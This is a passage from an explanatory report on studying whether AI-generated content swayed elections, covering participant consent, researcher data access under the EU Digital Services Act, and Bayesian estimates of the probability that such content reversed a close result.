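Allcott and colleagues' study provides a reasonable model for consent. Participants agreed to share their activity data, and the researchers told them that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned political ads. An institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people, approved the study. The researchers also set a rule in advance, as in clinical trials, to stop the experiment if it harmed participants' welfare much more than expected. Participants in Velez and colleagues'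 experiment also knew they were in a study, and the hidden arguments concerned a policy instead of a candidate.

Asking for consent makes the sample smaller and less typical. Of the 988,247 Facebook users who clicked on Meta's invitation, 193,880 agreed to take part. Platforms could get far more precise estimates by experimenting on everyone without asking, but a company that secretly varied what millions of voters saw before an election would be doing much the same as what people fear from AI companies. Consent seems worth the loss of precision, at least for any experiment that adds political content.

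### Access to data

Outside researchers have lost much of their access to social media data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Companies constantly run large experiments, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that they seldom disclose them and that partnerships with academics are rare and selective. The terms of a partnership also matter. In the 2020 study, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and Meta could not block publication.

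The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these companies must provide data for research on systemic risks in the EU, including negative effects on elections. There are two routes:

- **Public data:** Researchers ask the company directly. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, but don't need to belong to a university.
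- **Non-public data:** Researchers at a recognized research institution apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide and can extend that period. They must also publish their results free of charge.

Both routes are difficult in practice. The European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with EU transparency requirements and gave the company six months to carry it out. The data researchers do get can be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that data from the official research tools differ from what ordinary users see, a serious problem for measuring reach.

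*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data on Romania's annulled election. They asked for data on paid influencers and political live streams, including content that users had reported and records of sharing outside the platform. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and learned on February 19, 2026 that they had failed five of seven requirements. The Irish regulator did not accept their proof that they were qualified researchers because the documents weren't in an official language of Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs their university's lawyers and security staff.

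The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports a May meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests for non-public data. Regulators had approved none as of mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. A wait of 80 working days is about 16 weeks, longer than many campaigns, so researchers who want data on a late surge of AI content need to apply before anyone knows whether there will be one.

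Article 40 gives access to data that companies hold, but it doesn't oblige them to run a holdout. Researchers have asked for data from the A/B tests in which platforms try out features on some users and not others. This could be the most useful request, because a past test that happened to change how much AI content people saw would supply a randomized comparison without a new experiment.

The law came to cover chatbots when the Commission added ChatGPT to its list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, researchers may face disputes over which conversation data they can request. Such requests also raise privacy concerns. The law covers only risks in the EU, so it offers little help in studying US elections.

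Researchers can run experiments on open platforms without the company's permission. On Bluesky, outsiders can build their own apps, moderation services and feeds, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using these for experiments. Researchers could offer volunteers a custom feed and filter out AI content for a random half of them. But Bluesky has far fewer users than Facebook or TikTok, and they are unlikely to be typical voters, so we could infer little about a national election from a null result there.

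### From an estimated effect to the probability of a reversal

Suppose one of these studies estimates that AI-generated content moved the margin by 0.3 points toward the winner, with a standard error of 0.4, and the winner led by 0.5. The content reversed the result if the true shift was more than 0.5 points. Under a flat prior, which treats every possible shift as equally likely before the study, the true shift follows a bell curve centered on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that it exceeds 0.5 is

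P = 1 − Φ((0.5 − 0.3) / 0.4) = 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The probability that the content changed the winner is about 31 percent.

This estimate is far from statistically significant, so a newspaper might report that the study found no effect. But significance tests compare the shift with zero, and whether the content changed the outcome depends on how the shift compares with the margin. If the estimate were 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.05, it would be significant, and the content would almost certainly have had an effect, but almost certainly one too small to change the winner.

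The probability of a reversal also depends on the prior, which is what someone believed about the shift before seeing the study. Someone might doubt that content reaching a tenth of voters often switches more than a net 1.5 percent of those it reaches, in either direction. A bell curve for the shift, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, could represent that belief. Combining this prior with the study lowers the probability of a reversal from 31 percent to 5 percent.

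Researchers can instead base the prior on earlier experiments. Coppock and colleagues started with a very wide prior, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and updated it with four experiments on digital ads. This gave an average effect on vote choice of 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If AI ads reached 10 percent of voters and were as effective as those ads, the expected shift in the margin would be 0.14 points, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Under this prior, the probability of a reversal is practically zero. People who accept the same study can therefore still reach different conclusions if they disagree about whether older ads are a good guide to AI-generated content.

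The calculation so far assumes that a study estimated the shift in the margin directly. More often, researchers will multiply the effect on people who saw the content by an estimate of its reach. Suppose the content switched a net 1.5 percent of the people it reached, with a standard error of 2 points. If it reached 10 percent of voters, the shift is again 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The next table shows the results if it reached half or twice as many voters, again with a flat prior and a margin of 0.5 points.

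| Reach | Estimated shift in margin | Standard error | Probability of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.8 | 55% |

If the three levels of reach are equally likely, the average probability is 30 percent, almost the same as before. But the standard deviation of the shift rises from 0.4 to about 0.56 points, and the probability could be anywhere from 4 to 55 percent depending on the true reach. Quadrupling the experiment's sample would halve the standard error of the effect, but the probability would still range from nearly zero to 60 percent depending on reach. Measuring reach would therefore be more useful here, and it usually costs less.

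The probability of a reversal should also allow for differences between elections. At a reach of 10 percent, reversing the result would take an effect of 2.5 points. If an experiment elsewhere gave the same estimate of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.2, and true effects vary between elections with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability of a reversal would be about 16 percent. It would be close to zero if effects did not vary.

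These probabilities can still support a conclusion about many races together. If AI-generated content had a 5 percent chance of reversing each of 20 close races, the expected number of reversals is one, although nobody could say which race was reversed. The chances can be added this way even when the races share the same uncertain estimate of the effect. But an expected number of one doesn't mean that at least one reversal is likely, because an estimate that is too high for one race may be too high for all of them.
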